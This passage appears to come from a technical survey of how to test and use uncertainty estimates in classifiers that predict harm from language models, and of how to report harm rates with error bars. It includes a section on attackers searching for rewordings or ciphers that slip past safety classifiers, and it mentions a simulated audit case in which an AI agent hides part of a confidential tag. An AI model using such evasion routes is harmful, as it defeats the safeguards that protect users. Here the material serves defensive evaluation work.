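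| Test | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration of the harm probability | About 20% of the held-out prompts that receive 0.2 end in a harm event | Only 5% of them do, or 50% |
| Aleatoric part against repeated labels | Prompts with a high aleatoric part get mixed labels when the testers rerun them | These prompts get the same label every time |
| Epistemic part against unfamiliar inputs | Kinds of prompt missing from the training data get higher values than familiar prompts | They get similar or lower values |
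| Learning curve | More labels shrink the epistemic part and leave the aleatoric part roughly level | Both parts shrink, or the epistemic part grows |
| Correlation | The two parts put prompts in clearly different orders | They put prompts in almost the same order |

### Calibration of the harm probability

Testers group held-out prompts with similar predictions and compare each group's mean prediction with its share of harm events. Even a perfectly calibrated model will show some gap. With 100 prompts per group and a true harm rate of 20%, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.03. Testers can estimate how large a gap to expect by drawing artificial labels from the model's own probabilities and repeating the calculation. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *ProbabilityBench* with a stricter test that checks calibration within subgroups. Their estimated error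 was above zero even for the exact probabilities, which they knew because they had simulated the data.

Current safety classifiers often fail the calibration test. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reports that Liu and colleagues audited nine dedicated guard models on twelve benchmarks in 2025 and found them overconfident. Hu tested six general-purpose language models on 1,398 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. Each model chose whether to flag an item or let it pass, and its confidence was the probability it gave to the option it chose.

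| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 0.126 |

All six models were overconfident, though they are small open models well behind the current frontier. Llama-3.1-8B was right on 54% of the items, and its calibration error implies an average confidence of about 90%. Four dedicated guard models raised fewer false alarms and were better calibrated, but several of them missed more harmful items outside the categories they were built for.

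An overall calibration error can hide large errors in opposite directions. OLMo-2-7B had almost the lowest calibration error in the table but missed more than half of the harmful items. The error for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.030 on harmful items but 0.730 on harmless ones. Testers should therefore calculate calibration error separately for each class. Temperature scaling with one number per model cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but changed no decisions, so Llama-3.1-8B would still flag 85% of the harmless items.

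Calibration also depends on how common harm is. Suppose a model is well calibrated on a balanced set like Hu's and gives an item a harm probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 2% of items are harmful in ordinary use, and harmful and harmless items otherwise look the same as before, the odds should be 49 times lower, which gives a probability of about 7.5%.

Calibration can also fail on new kinds of prompt, and a random held-out set won't reveal this. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) ran three guard models on 13 safety datasets. The models' average accuracies were between 58% and 69%, and they missed about half of the unsafe inputs. The team then trained separate models to estimate the probability that a guard model's verdict was correct, each time leaving out one whole dataset and testing on it. On the left-out datasets, the estimates often became poorly calibrated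 but could still rank verdicts by reliability. Testers of a harm model should likewise hold out entire attack types or data sources and report calibration for each one.

### Aleatoric estimates against repeated labels

Testers check the aleatoric part by rerunning each held-out prompt several times, with a new rater each time, and comparing the disagreement among the labels with the model's estimate. Rater datasets such as DICES allow a similar check for a model that predicts how people judge a fixed text.

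Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, set the pattern for these tests. They reimplemented 19 methods, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, the Laplace approximation, SWAG and evidential networks, and ran them on 13 tasks. Their main experiments used ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. They started 18 of the methods from the same kind of pretrained 50-layer network, trained each for 50 passes over the data, and repeated the best settings with five random seeds.

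Several people had labelled each test photograph, and Mucsányi and colleagues used the entropy of those labels as the true aleatoric uncertainty. They compared it with each method's estimate by *rank correlation*, which is 1 if the photographs fall in the same order on both measures and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Nearly every method scored between 0.37 and 0.46, and none stood out.

Even a perfect aleatoric estimate can have a correlation far below 1, because disagreement among a few labels is a noisy measure. Suppose half the prompts have a harm probability of 0.5 and the other half 0.02, and the testers collect two labels for each. A perfect estimate would have a correlation of only 0.52 with whether the two labels differ. Testers can calculate this ceiling by drawing artificial labels from the model's probabilities, as in the calibration test. They should also check the average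 aleatoric variance, which should be half the share of pairs whose labels differ. If 18% of pairs differ, the average should be 0.09, so a model that gives 0.15 is 0.06 too high, whatever the correlation.

### Epistemic estimates against unfamiliar inputs

Testers can leave certain kinds of prompt, such as one language, one cipher and one style of role-play, out of training and then check whether the harm model's epistemic uncertainty is higher on them. The usual score is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar prompt gets a higher epistemic uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

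Mucsányi and colleagues used mildly distorted photographs for the unfamiliar half of their test, which lowered a network's accuracy by 27%. The methods' AUROCs varied widely. The lowest was 0.675, from a method designed to measure the distance between a new image and the training data. The Mahalanobis method, which also measures such a distance, did best, but it was the only one tuned on exactly these distortions, and its lead disappeared when they became slightly stronger. A harm model tuned to recognise one cipher may fail in the same way on another.

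The formulas for splitting uncertainty gave disappointing results here. Among methods that produce a spread of predictions, the best was a *shallow ensemble*, in which several output layers share one network. It did no better than a single ordinary network when Mucsányi and colleagues scored it by the epistemic part of the entropy split instead of by whichever summary of the spread worked best.

Testers should also compare unfamiliar prompts with familiar ones whose labels are mixed, like the two prompts with the same prediction of 0.5, because only a working epistemic estimate can tell these apart. If most of the familiar prompts are plainly harmless, total uncertainty is enough to separate them from prompts in a new cipher, so the test won't show whether the split works.

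### The learning curve

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the model gets more labels, while aleatoric uncertainty should stay roughly the same. Testers can check this by training the harm model on random subsets of, say, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 labels and comparing the average of each part over the same held-out prompts.

The one-parameter harm model illustrates a passing result. With 3 harmful outputs in 20, the epistemic variance is 0.0061 and the aleatoric variance is 0.121. With 30 in 200, they are 0.0006 and 0.127. Ten times as many labels cut the epistemic part by a factor of nearly ten, while the aleatoric part barely changed. If the prior and likelihood are right, the epistemic part must fall on average. It equals the total uncertainty about the next outcome minus the aleatoric part, and more labels can't raise the expected total, while the expected aleatoric part stays the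 same. For prompts in an unfamiliar cipher, the extra labels must include some for prompts in that cipher.

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found a failure of this test. They trained ensembles of ten 18-layer networks on subsets of a ten-class photograph dataset. Above about a thousand photographs, epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew, as it should. Below that, it rose, so the ensembles trained on the fewest photographs had the lowest epistemic uncertainty. With so little data, it was also about the same for correct and incorrect predictions, although it separated them clearly with large training sets.

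### Epistemic collapse in large networks

Fellaji and Pennerath then varied network size as well, using simpler networks with two hidden layers, and tested both ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. On handwritten digits, epistemic uncertainty fell as the networks grew, even when the amount of training data stayed the same. On the photographs, it collapsed when large networks had little data, although the researchers had expected it to be highest there. The larger networks were somewhat more accurate than the smaller ones, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

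The collapse also made the networks worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. When tested on photographs of house numbers, which were absent from the training data, large networks trained on little data had an AUROC below 0.5. This is worse than guessing, and it happened because their epistemic uncertainty was lower on the house numbers than on familiar photographs. Small networks trained on a lot of data also scored below 0.5, which Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain. A large harm model trained from scratch on a few hundred expert labels would be in much the same position as the large networks. Fine-tuned language models start from pretrained weights, so the result may not apply to them exactly.

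One possible cause is averaging inside the network. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) begins with a case in which averaging is certain to hide disagreement. Suppose each network gives the cipher prompt either 0.02 or 0.98, with equal probability, so the variance between networks is 0.23. If testers combine the networks into groups of ten and treat each group's average as one posterior sample, the variance between groups is 0.023. With groups of a hundred, it is 0.0023. The networks still disagree as much as before, but most of the disagreement is now within the groups, where the usual formula doesn't count it.

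Kirsch suggests that a wide network works like one of these groups. Its layers add up the outputs of many units, which may represent different ways of fitting the data, and the sum hides their differences. Two wide networks would then give similar answers for the same reason two large groups do. He also points to a theory of infinitely wide networks in which, under suitable conditions, training reaches the same function from any starting weights. He calls this connection speculative and acknowledges that the results could have other explanations.

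Small ensembles worsen the effect, because with only five or ten samples most of the uncertainty about rare harms has to count as aleatoric. The collapse is also partly a change in the scale of the uncertainty values. When Kirsch widened networks trained on handwritten digits, their epistemic uncertainty shrank but separated digits from pictures of clothing slightly better. A harm model with this problem could still rank prompts usefully, but a fixed threshold such as "send to a reviewer above 0.1 bits" would stop working after a change to a larger network.

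Kirsch splits a trained network into smaller parts that each make their own prediction, and measures how much the predictions disagree. This recovered some of the lost epistemic uncertainty in both simple networks and large image classifiers. A more direct remedy is to compare the reported epistemic part with the squared error estimated from pairs of labels, and rescale the epistemic part accordingly. Rescaling works only where some disagreement between predictions remains.

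### Correlation between the two parts

If the aleatoric and epistemic parts always rise and fall together, testers learn no more from two numbers than from one. Mucsányi and colleagues calculated both parts of the entropy split for twelve methods and found rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet. On a smaller set of photographs in ten classes, eleven of the twelve methods had correlations of at least 0.93. A different formula for splitting the uncertainty gave similar results.

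Some correlation between the two parts is legitimate, because ambiguous photographs are rare in ImageNet and so a network has less data about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found that the Mahalanobis method's estimates were unrelated to labeller disagreement and had a correlation of only 0.15 with an ordinary network's uncertainty. These two separate measures, each good at one task, were therefore more distinct than the two parts of any single split.

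A yes-or-no harm event makes the correlation between the two parts hard to interpret. If the harm model is equally unsure of the score on every prompt, with variance v, the aleatoric part is about p(1 − p) and the epistemic part about [p(1 − p)]²v, where p is the harm probability. Both are small for prompts that are almost certainly safe and largest near p = 0.5, so they rank the prompts in the same order. Among prompts with the same average harm probability, total uncertainty is fixed, so the aleatoric part falls by as much as the epistemic part rises. Testers can avoid most of the first effect by using the variance of the scores as the epistemic measure. They should still treat a high correlation as a reason to look more closely at the other tests, not as proof of failure.

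### Ambiguous questions and language models

Since 2025, researchers have asked the same question about language models instead of photographs. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) argue that uncertainty measures for language models have looked good mainly because researchers tested them on questions with a single correct answer. Such questions have no aleatoric uncertainty. If a model splits its probability evenly between two answers, at most half goes to the correct one, so a wide spread always indicates ignorance. When a question has several correct answers, the same spread may come from a model that knows all of them.

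They built two sets of questions with estimates of how likely each correct answer is. For a question asking for a princess in *Frozen*, for example, they counted 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna in connection with the question, giving probabilities of 67% and 33%. They then measured how far each language model's answers were from these probabilities. Existing uncertainty measures, including the disagreement within an ensemble, barely predicted this error.

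Tomov and colleagues also prove that high mutual information doesn't guarantee a large error. Suppose half the posterior samples give a prompt a harm probability of 0, the other half give it 1, and the true probability is 0.5. Mutual information is at its maximum, yet the average prediction is exactly right. The average is right only by luck, though, since every sample is wrong. A handful of mixed labels would rule out all the samples, so testers would have good reason to collect labels for that prompt. The poor experimental results are a more serious problem than this proof, and they matter for harm models because most harm labels involve some chance.

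A follow-up, *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller loss. The researchers wrote 539 questions in three versions: one with a single answer, one that accepts any of several answers, and one too vague to answer without clarification. They tested 16 uncertainty measures on five language models by discarding the most uncertain answers first and checking how much the rest improved. Discarding at random scores 0 and a perfect order scores 1. The best measure scored 0.644 on questions with a single answer but 0.392 when several were acceptable. The score for asking the models to state their own confidence fell further, from 0.611 to 0.262. With all three versions mixed, no measure scored above 0.426.

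The gap between "nearly useless" and 0.4 probably arises because the two teams counted different things as errors. Goloburda and colleagues accepted any valid answer, whereas Tomov and colleagues required the right probability for each answer. A harm model faces the second, harder task because it must distinguish a 5% risk from a 30% risk.

Knowing which questions are ambiguous helps predict errors from uncertainty. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, found that uncertainty predicted errors well on clear questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. They trained one error predictor for each kind of question and used an estimate of ambiguity to choose between them. Adding information about ambiguity improved some measures by more than 10 points on a 100-point scale. Ambiguity was difficult to recognise, however.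 On a standard set of ambiguous questions, no single uncertainty score had an AUROC above 0.55, while features from inside the language model reached about 0.7.

Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, go further by training two separate outputs on a frozen language model's features, instead of deriving both uncertainties from one set of predictions. One output predicts how much the human labellers disagreed, and the other predicts how far the model's probability is from the label. The correlation between the outputs fell to about zero, compared with more than 0.7 for standard methods, and accuracy did not fall.

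Low correlation alone is weak evidence because, as Mukherjee and colleagues point out, two outputs could be unrelated and both wrong. They therefore also check each output against its intended target, but their target for the epistemic output has a flaw that would matter in a harm model. On the familiar prompt, a perfect prediction of 0.5 is 0.5 away from either label, so an output trained on that distance would be high even though there is no epistemic uncertainty. Training it on the product of the prediction's differences from a pair of labels would avoid this.

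### Rescaling the two parts separately

Temperature scaling changes all the scores by the same factor. It can't help a harm model that is too unsure about familiar prompts and too sure about unfamiliar ones, since correcting one error makes the other worse. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, use two numbers in place of one. If network k in an ensemble gives a prompt the score s_k, and the average score is s̄, the new score is

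$$s_k' = \frac{\bar s + c_2\,(s_k - \bar s)}{c_1}$$

The constant c₁ is an ordinary temperature, which mainly adjusts the aleatoric part, while c₂ scales the networks' disagreement around their average. JUCAL tests many combinations of the two and keeps the one with the lowest log loss on held-out labels. Besides those labels, it needs only the networks' outputs, so testers can apply it to an existing ensemble in minutes.

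For example, suppose two networks give a familiar prompt scores of 1.9 and 2.1 and an unfamiliar prompt scores of 1 and 3. The average harm probabilities are 0.88 and 0.84. With c₁ = 0.8 and c₂ = 3, they become 0.92 and 0.61. This makes the model more confident about the familiar prompt and much less confident about the unfamiliar one, which no single temperature could do.

On text classification with fine-tuned language models, Heiss and colleagues report that JUCAL lowered log loss by up to 15% compared with the best existing methods. An ensemble of five networks with JUCAL could outperform an ensemble of fifty with temperature scaling, while using a tenth of the computation to make predictions. They describe these results as preliminary.

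JUCAL multiplies existing disagreement among the networks, so it can't repair the split where they all agree on a wrong answer or where the epistemic part has collapsed to zero. It also chooses c₁ and c₂ by log loss, which depends only on the average probability, so a good fit doesn't show that either part is right. If the held-out labeled data include no unfamiliar prompts, they provide little evidence about the right value of c₂ for such prompts.

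### Higher-order calibration

*Higher-order calibration*, which Ahdritz and colleagues studied in 2024, tests the whole spread of predicted harm probabilities, whereas ordinary calibration tests the average. Testers group the prompts for which the harm model predicts the same distribution of harm probabilities. If half the posterior samples for a group are at 0.02 and half are at 0.98, then about half the prompts in that group should have a true harm probability of 0.02 and the rest 0.98.

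Nobody can observe those true probabilities, but repeated labels can check them indirectly. If the predicted spread is right, running each prompt in the group twice should give two harmless results on 48% of prompts, two harmful results on 48%, and one of each on 4%. If every prompt has a harm probability of 0.5, the shares will be about 25%, 25% and 50%. In that case, the model has classified aleatoric uncertainty as epistemic, an error that ordinary calibration can't detect.

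Two labels per prompt are enough to check the variance of the harm probabilities, but not the shape of their distribution. For example, in one group of prompts, half have a harm probability of 0.2 and half have 0.8. In another, 18% never lead to harm, 18% always do, and the rest have a probability of 0.5. Both groups have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.09, so pairs of labels have the same distribution in each. With ten runs per prompt, all ten are harmless for 5% of prompts in the first group and 18% in the second. This difference matters to testers who want to know whether any prompts never lead to harm.

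Like all calibration tests, this one checks groups of prompts and can't certify the estimate for a single prompt. A harm model that always reported the overall distribution of harm probabilities would pass, although it couldn't tell any two prompts apart. Testers also need enough prompts in each group, which is expensive when every prompt requires ten runs and ten raters.

An easier first test uses simulated data. Dai and colleagues write short case descriptions from a model of the world that they fully control, so they know the exact probability of each outcome. One of their three settings is a safety audit, in which an AI agent may have hidden part of a confidential tag in a file name. A harm model that fails on such data is unlikely to do better on real labels. Success is weaker evidence, because real prompts differ from simulated ones in undocumented ways.

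### Inputs chosen by an adversary

All five tests use prompts that the testers sampled or held out. An attacker searches for a prompt that the harm model gets wrong, and can try as many as they like. Suppose one in 10,000 rewordings of a harmful request receives a low harm probability from every posterior sample. A test on 1,000 random rewordings would miss this weakness about 90% of the time, but an attacker who tries 50,000 would have a more than 99% chance of finding such a rewording. Low epistemic uncertainty on that prompt doesn't show that the harm estimate is right, because the attacker selected the prompt for having low uncertainty.

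There was some hope that Bayesian networks could resist such attacks. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, proved that an ideal Bayesian network can't be fooled if it meets two main conditions. It must treat inputs as equivalent when they differ only in irrelevant ways, such as a picture and the same picture shifted to the left. It must also be uncertain about every input that is far from both the training data and all equivalent versions of that data. Near the data, the network's output changes too gradually for a small alteration to reverse a confident answer. Everywhere else, the network has low confidence and can decline to answer.

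The proof also assumes that the network fits its training data perfectly and that no training input has both labels. Harm models meet none of these requirements. No known network treats all paraphrases, translations and encodings of a request alike, and labels for the same prompt often differ. If the network represents the cipher prompt as gibberish, it will be confident about an input that is far from anything it has learned.

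Approximating the posterior adds another weakness. Gal and Smith sampled small networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on artificial images of digits, and found that uncertainty was high on manipulated images, as the theory predicts. With Monte Carlo dropout, an approximation, the network was wrongly confident in some regions far from the training data, although dropout had seemed to be an effective defence in earlier studies. Gal and Smith designed an attack that searches for these regions, and a partial defence. Fairly simple attacks have since fooled Bayesian networks with better approximations too.

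Testers who expect adversaries should therefore attack the harm model themselves. They should look for harmful prompts that the model gives both a low harm probability and a low epistemic uncertainty, since an attack aimed only at the probability may leave the uncertainty high enough to reveal the prompt. Successful prompts are useful as training data, but once the model has been trained on them, they no longer measure how well it would resist a new attack. Measuring that requires a new search against the retrained model, preferably by people who did not take part in the first one.

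## Choosing which prompts to test and reporting the harm rate

Each label requires one run of the evaluated system and one verdict from a judge, so testers have to choose between running new prompts and repeating old ones. New prompts are most useful where epistemic uncertainty is high, while repeats are most useful when testers need the harm rate of particular prompts and the randomness of single outputs is the main source of error.

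### Dividing 1,000 outputs

Suppose the harm rate over all prompts is 10%. The harm probability varies between prompts with a variance of 0.04, and the average variance of an output given its prompt, p(1 − p), is 0.05. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives the standard error of the measured rate when testers draw n prompts at random and run each one K times:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(0.04 + \frac{0.05}{K}\right)}$$

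| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Total outputs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.0095 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.021 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.0095 |

Running 1,000 different prompts once each gives a 95% interval of about ±1.9 percentage points, while running 100 prompts ten times each gives about ±4.2 points. Repeated runs average out only the within-prompt variance of 0.05, so even unlimited runs of the same 100 prompts would leave a standard error of 2 percentage points.

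Repeating runs is worthwhile when new prompts are expensive, for example because an expert has to write them. The best number of runs per prompt is √[(cost of a prompt ÷ cost of a run) × (0.05 ÷ 0.04)]. If a prompt costs 20 times as much as a run, the best number is five.

If the testers care only about a fixed list of prompts, the variance between prompts no longer contributes to the error, and ten runs of each of 100 prompts give a standard error of √(0.05/1,000), or 0.007. The testers can reduce it further by making the number of runs for each prompt proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the harm probability predicted by the harm model. A prompt with a harm probability of 0.5 should get 3.6 times as many runs as one at 0.02.

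Miller warns against pooling repeated outputs as if they were independent. In the example with 100 prompts, pooling would give a standard error of 0.0095, less than half the correct value. It is also a mistake to lower the evaluated system's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses words, unless the testers want to study the system at the lower temperature. If a system chooses between two one-word answers and gives the harmful one 10% of the time, it will never give the harmful answer at temperature zero.

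### Choosing prompts by mutual information

Testers can use the harm model to choose which prompts to test next. *Bayesian active learning by disagreement*, or BALD, picks the prompts with the highest mutual information. It would choose the cipher prompt (0.86 bits) over the familiar prompt (0 bits), whereas selecting by total uncertainty would rank them equally. Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026) prove in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* that mutual information falls to zero as data accumulate, provided the model can represent the truth and training converges to it. But where the epistemic and aleatoric estimates are as highly correlated as Mucsányi and colleagues found, BALD picks much the same prompts as selecting by total uncertainty.

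BALD can waste labels when testers choose many prompts at once. If all cipher prompts behave alike in every posterior sample, a hundred cipher prompts could fill the top of the list. After one is labeled harmful, the mutual information of each of the other 99 would fall from 0.86 to about 0.10 bits. Testers should label in small batches, update the model between batches, and limit the number of similar prompts in each batch.

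A prompt can also have high mutual information without mattering to the overall harm rate. If one request in 100,000 uses the cipher, finding out how the evaluated system handles it would change the rate by only about a thousandth of a percentage point. Testers who are looking for weaknesses should still run it, because an attacker could use the cipher every time. For an estimate of the overall rate R, a better criterion is the information that a label gives about R itself, which Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026) use in *BayesAME*. In their Gaussian model it is

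$$\text{gain} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho^2)$$

where ρ is the correlation between the label and R, given the labels so far. A label is thus most valuable if it would change the predictions for many other prompts.

BayesAME gets these correlations from the scores of earlier models on the same test items. If earlier models scored alike on two groups of items, it assumes that the new model will too. It stops testing when the estimate has settled and its 95% interval is narrower than a limit the user sets. Cordero Encinar and colleagues report that this selection beats random sampling, which earlier work had questioned. But when many items have the same scores from every earlier model, they return to random selection, because the new model may still score differently on those items. Such ties are likely when harm labels are yes-or-no and there are only a few earlier models.

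### Choosing prompts near a risk threshold

Sometimes testers only need to know whether a harm probability is above some limit, τ. Long scores each candidate by its uncertainty divided by its distance from the limit:

$$a = \frac{\sqrt{v}}{|\bar p - \tau| + \epsilon}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Because v is the total variance (which Long also miscalculates by counting the epistemic part twice), the score is high even for prompts about which there is nothing left to learn. Suppose the limit is 5% and ignore ε. If every posterior sample gives a prompt 6%, it scores 24. If four samples give a second prompt 1% and a fifth gives it 26%, it has the same mean and scores 26. All the samples already agree that the first prompt is above the limit, so another label for it is useless. Replacing v with the epistemic variance changes the scores to 0 and 11, respectively.

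Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a more direct criterion in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, which extends a 2025 workshop paper by Longjohn and colleagues. They estimate how many prompts on a fixed list have a probability above the limit. If γ is the posterior probability that a prompt's probability is above the limit, that prompt adds γ(1 − γ) to the variance of the count. Their greedy method runs the prompt whose next output should reduce this variance most. The prompt at 6% adds 0, while the one on which the samples disagree adds 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

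The method needed 43–44% fewer outputs than cycling evenly through the prompts on two sets of tasks for AI agents, and over 50% fewer on a set of pairwise comparisons between two chatbots. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests that a model should refuse, it needed no fewer outputs when the limit was a 95% refusal rate. The model tested, GPT-4o-mini, refused most of the requests nearly every time, and confirming that a rate exceeds 95% takes many runs of the same prompt. With limits of 80% or lower, the method needed 54–84% fewer outputs.

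Safety evaluations usually need strict limits on harm probability, where choosing prompts selectively saves the least testing. With a uniform prior, it takes 58 harmless outputs in a row to be 95% sure that a prompt's harm probability is below 5%. No selection rule can reduce this number if the model treats every prompt as unrelated to the others.

### Long's pipeline

Long (January 2026 version) describes a complete evaluation built around a Bayesian neural network. It aims to map the risk over both prompts and *decoding settings*, which control how a language model chooses its words. Besides temperature, these include *top-p*, which restricts the choice to the most probable words, and a penalty for repetition. A system that is safe at one combination of settings may not be safe at another.

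The pipeline has four stages:

1. **Sampling.** The testers start with settings spread evenly over the possible range and run each prompt several times, for example five. They train a network on the results to predict harm from the prompt and the settings, using Monte Carlo dropout or a deep ensemble. The score a, averaged over a batch of prompts, then picks the next settings to test.
2. **Stakeholders.** Each group with an interest in the result, such as moderators or developers, has its own mix of prompts, typical settings and prior beliefs about harm rates.
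3. **Judging.** An automatic judge scores the outputs, and a curve fitted to human or simulated ratings converts the scores into harm estimates.
4. **Final audit.** A mixture model, fitted to all the collected data, produces the risk report.

The sampling stage also needs a rule for how many times to run each prompt. Long writes the variance of an estimate for one prompt and its settings as the aleatoric variance divided by the number of runs, plus an epistemic term. In this formula, more runs reduce only the aleatoric term, though Long recommends them when either term is large. A large epistemic term is a better reason to test similar prompts and settings, once a few runs have shown how the evaluated system behaves with the original ones.

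The mixture model assumes that each output comes from one of several modes, such as refusals, mildly offensive replies and severe ones. Each mode has its own distribution of harm scores, and its share of the outputs depends on the prompt, the settings and the stakeholder. The model sets these shares by *stick-breaking*. For example, if the first mode takes 90% of the outputs and the second takes half of what remains, each of the second and third modes gets 5%. Long calls the full model a dependent Dirichlet process mixture.

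Long makes the handover because the network makes "unimodal assumptions", while harm may have several modes. The network can roughly map the safe settings within minutes, but Long considers it unsuitable for a final audit. The objection is reasonable for harm scores on a continuous scale. If 95% of outputs score 0.05 and 5% score 0.9, the mean is about 0.09, which describes neither group. Guilhoto and colleagues make a related point about choosing tests, because two hypotheses can have the same mean and variance but different peaks. They use an ensemble of networks that each output a mixture of bell curves, so a neural network can represent several modes too.

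The objection largely disappears for a yes-or-no harm event. If one mode makes up 95% of outputs and produces harm 1% of the time, and the other makes up 5% and produces harm 90% of the time, the harm probability is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.9, or about 5.5%. Independent labels from that prompt and setting have the same distribution as labels from a single process with that risk. The mixture may still fit how risk varies across prompts and settings better than the network does, but that has to be tested by comparing the two models on data.

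The intervals in the final audit can be too narrow because Long fits the mixture by variational inference with a factorised approximation. Mean-field inference causes the same problem in neural networks.

#### What the experiments show

Long reports two experiments. The first was fully simulated, including the outputs, the judge and the stakeholders. The simulated system had two settings, temperature and top-p, and three modes of harm whose shares rose and fell in waves as the settings changed. The mixture model recovered the true set of near-optimal settings, while a Gaussian process, a smooth statistical model without separate modes, often underestimated the worst risks. Choosing tests actively took 40% fewer evaluations than spreading them evenly. The mixture model had an advantage because the data came from a mixture of modes.

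The other experiment used a real language model, identified by Long only as "an open LLM (e.g., Llama-2)". The model answered prompts from two public collections, RealToxicityPrompts and BOLD, ten times each over a grid of three settings. An automatic toxicity detector, calibrated on a small set of human ratings, scored the answers. The experiment simulated the three stakeholder groups. Average toxicity was low at many settings, but the worst outputs became much more toxic at high temperature and low top-p. Active selection needed 30% fewer runs to reach the same posterior width.

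Long doesn't report the number of prompts or error bars for the 30%. Two posteriors of the same width can also differ in accuracy, since a model that fits badly can produce a narrow posterior around the wrong value. The experiments make the pipeline plausible, but they don't show how much it would save in an evaluation of a current system, or whether the network chose better tests than a simpler model would have.

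### An interval for the overall harm rate

To report a harm rate, the testers need a set of prompts that represents the use they care about. Prompts that an active method selected do not, because it favours uncertain cases. If 40% of them lead to harm, the rate in ordinary use may still be 4%. The testers should apply the harm model to a random sample of prompts from ordinary use, which don't need labels, and calculate the interval from the posterior samples:

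1. Take one posterior sample and run it on every prompt in the random sample.
2. Average the resulting harm probabilities. This is that posterior sample's estimate of the harm rate.
3. Repeat for all the other posterior samples.
4. Report the mean of the estimates, and the range that contains the middle 95% of them.

The testers must average within each posterior sample before comparing samples, because errors on different prompts are related. The variance of the average harm rate R over N prompts includes every pair of prompts:

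$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^N\sum_{j=1}^N \mathrm{Cov}(p_i, p_j)$$

Treating the errors as independent drops all the terms with i ≠ j. Suppose 50 of 1,000 prompts use the cipher. Half the posterior samples give all 50 a harm probability of 0.02, and the other half give them 0.98. Every sample gives the remaining 950 prompts 0.02. The harm rate is therefore either 2% or 6.8%, with equal probability. Under independence, the standard error would be 0.34 percentage points, and the 95% interval would run from 3.7% to 5.1%, which excludes both possible values.

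The safety classifiers that Alderete and colleagues retrained with different seeds made shared errors of this kind.

Small ensembles have too few members to give a 95% interval. If the true rate and the estimates of K ensemble members were all independent draws from the same distribution, the true rate would fall outside the members' range with probability 2/(K + 1). That probability is one in three with five members and drops to 5% with 39.

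#### Error from the choice of prompts

The spread between posterior samples measures uncertainty about the network's weights, but not the error from drawing one random set of prompts instead of another. In the earlier example, even if the weights were known perfectly, an average over 100 prompts would have a standard error of √(0.04/100), or 0.02. With 100,000 unlabelled prompts, it would be 0.0006. Adding these prompts takes little compute, since the harm model can process them without running the evaluated system. But they would not reduce the uncertainty about whether the cipher is safe.

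The testers can include both errors in the interval by drawing a new set of prompts with replacement from the original set before averaging each posterior sample. If the prompts come in groups, such as paraphrases of one attack, the testers should draw whole groups. Miller found that accounting for groups tripled the standard error on one reading test, in which many questions shared a passage.

Neither error covers a harm model that is wrong in the same direction in every posterior sample. The testers can correct for this by running a separate random sample of n prompts and adding the average gap between labels and predictions:

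$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar p(x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[H_j - \bar p(x_j)\big]$$

If the model predicts 6% on average over the N prompts, but labels in the separate sample exceed its predictions by an average of one percentage point, the corrected estimate is 7%. The harm model must not have trained on these n labels. Because the correction removes the model's average error, the interval should use the standard error of the gap between labels and predictions. Cordero Encinar and colleagues use an estimator of the same form when many test items have identical records.

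Testers who compare two systems should run both on the same prompts. Suppose each system has the variances from the budget example, and the two systems' harm probabilities have a correlation of 0.5. With 1,000 outputs per system, the standard error of the difference is 0.0118 if the systems share prompts and 0.0134 if they don't.

### Measuring the worst prompts

A *tail measure* shows whether harm is spread evenly over the prompts or concentrated on a few of them. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which comes from finance and which Long also uses, is the average over the worst part of a distribution. If every prompt has a 3% risk of harm, the CVaR for the worst 5% of prompts is also 3%. If 3% of prompts always lead to harm and the rest never do, the average harm rate is still 3%, but the CVaR is 60%.

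Long defines CVaR over the outputs of a single prompt at a single setting, which is useful for continuous toxicity scores. With yes-or-no outcomes, this adds no information, because the worst 5% of outputs from any prompt with a harm probability above 5% are all harmful. The testers should therefore calculate CVaR for a harm event across prompts. They should also avoid Long's formula, which averages over the worst outputs and then divides by their share again, making the result for the worst 5% 20 times too large.

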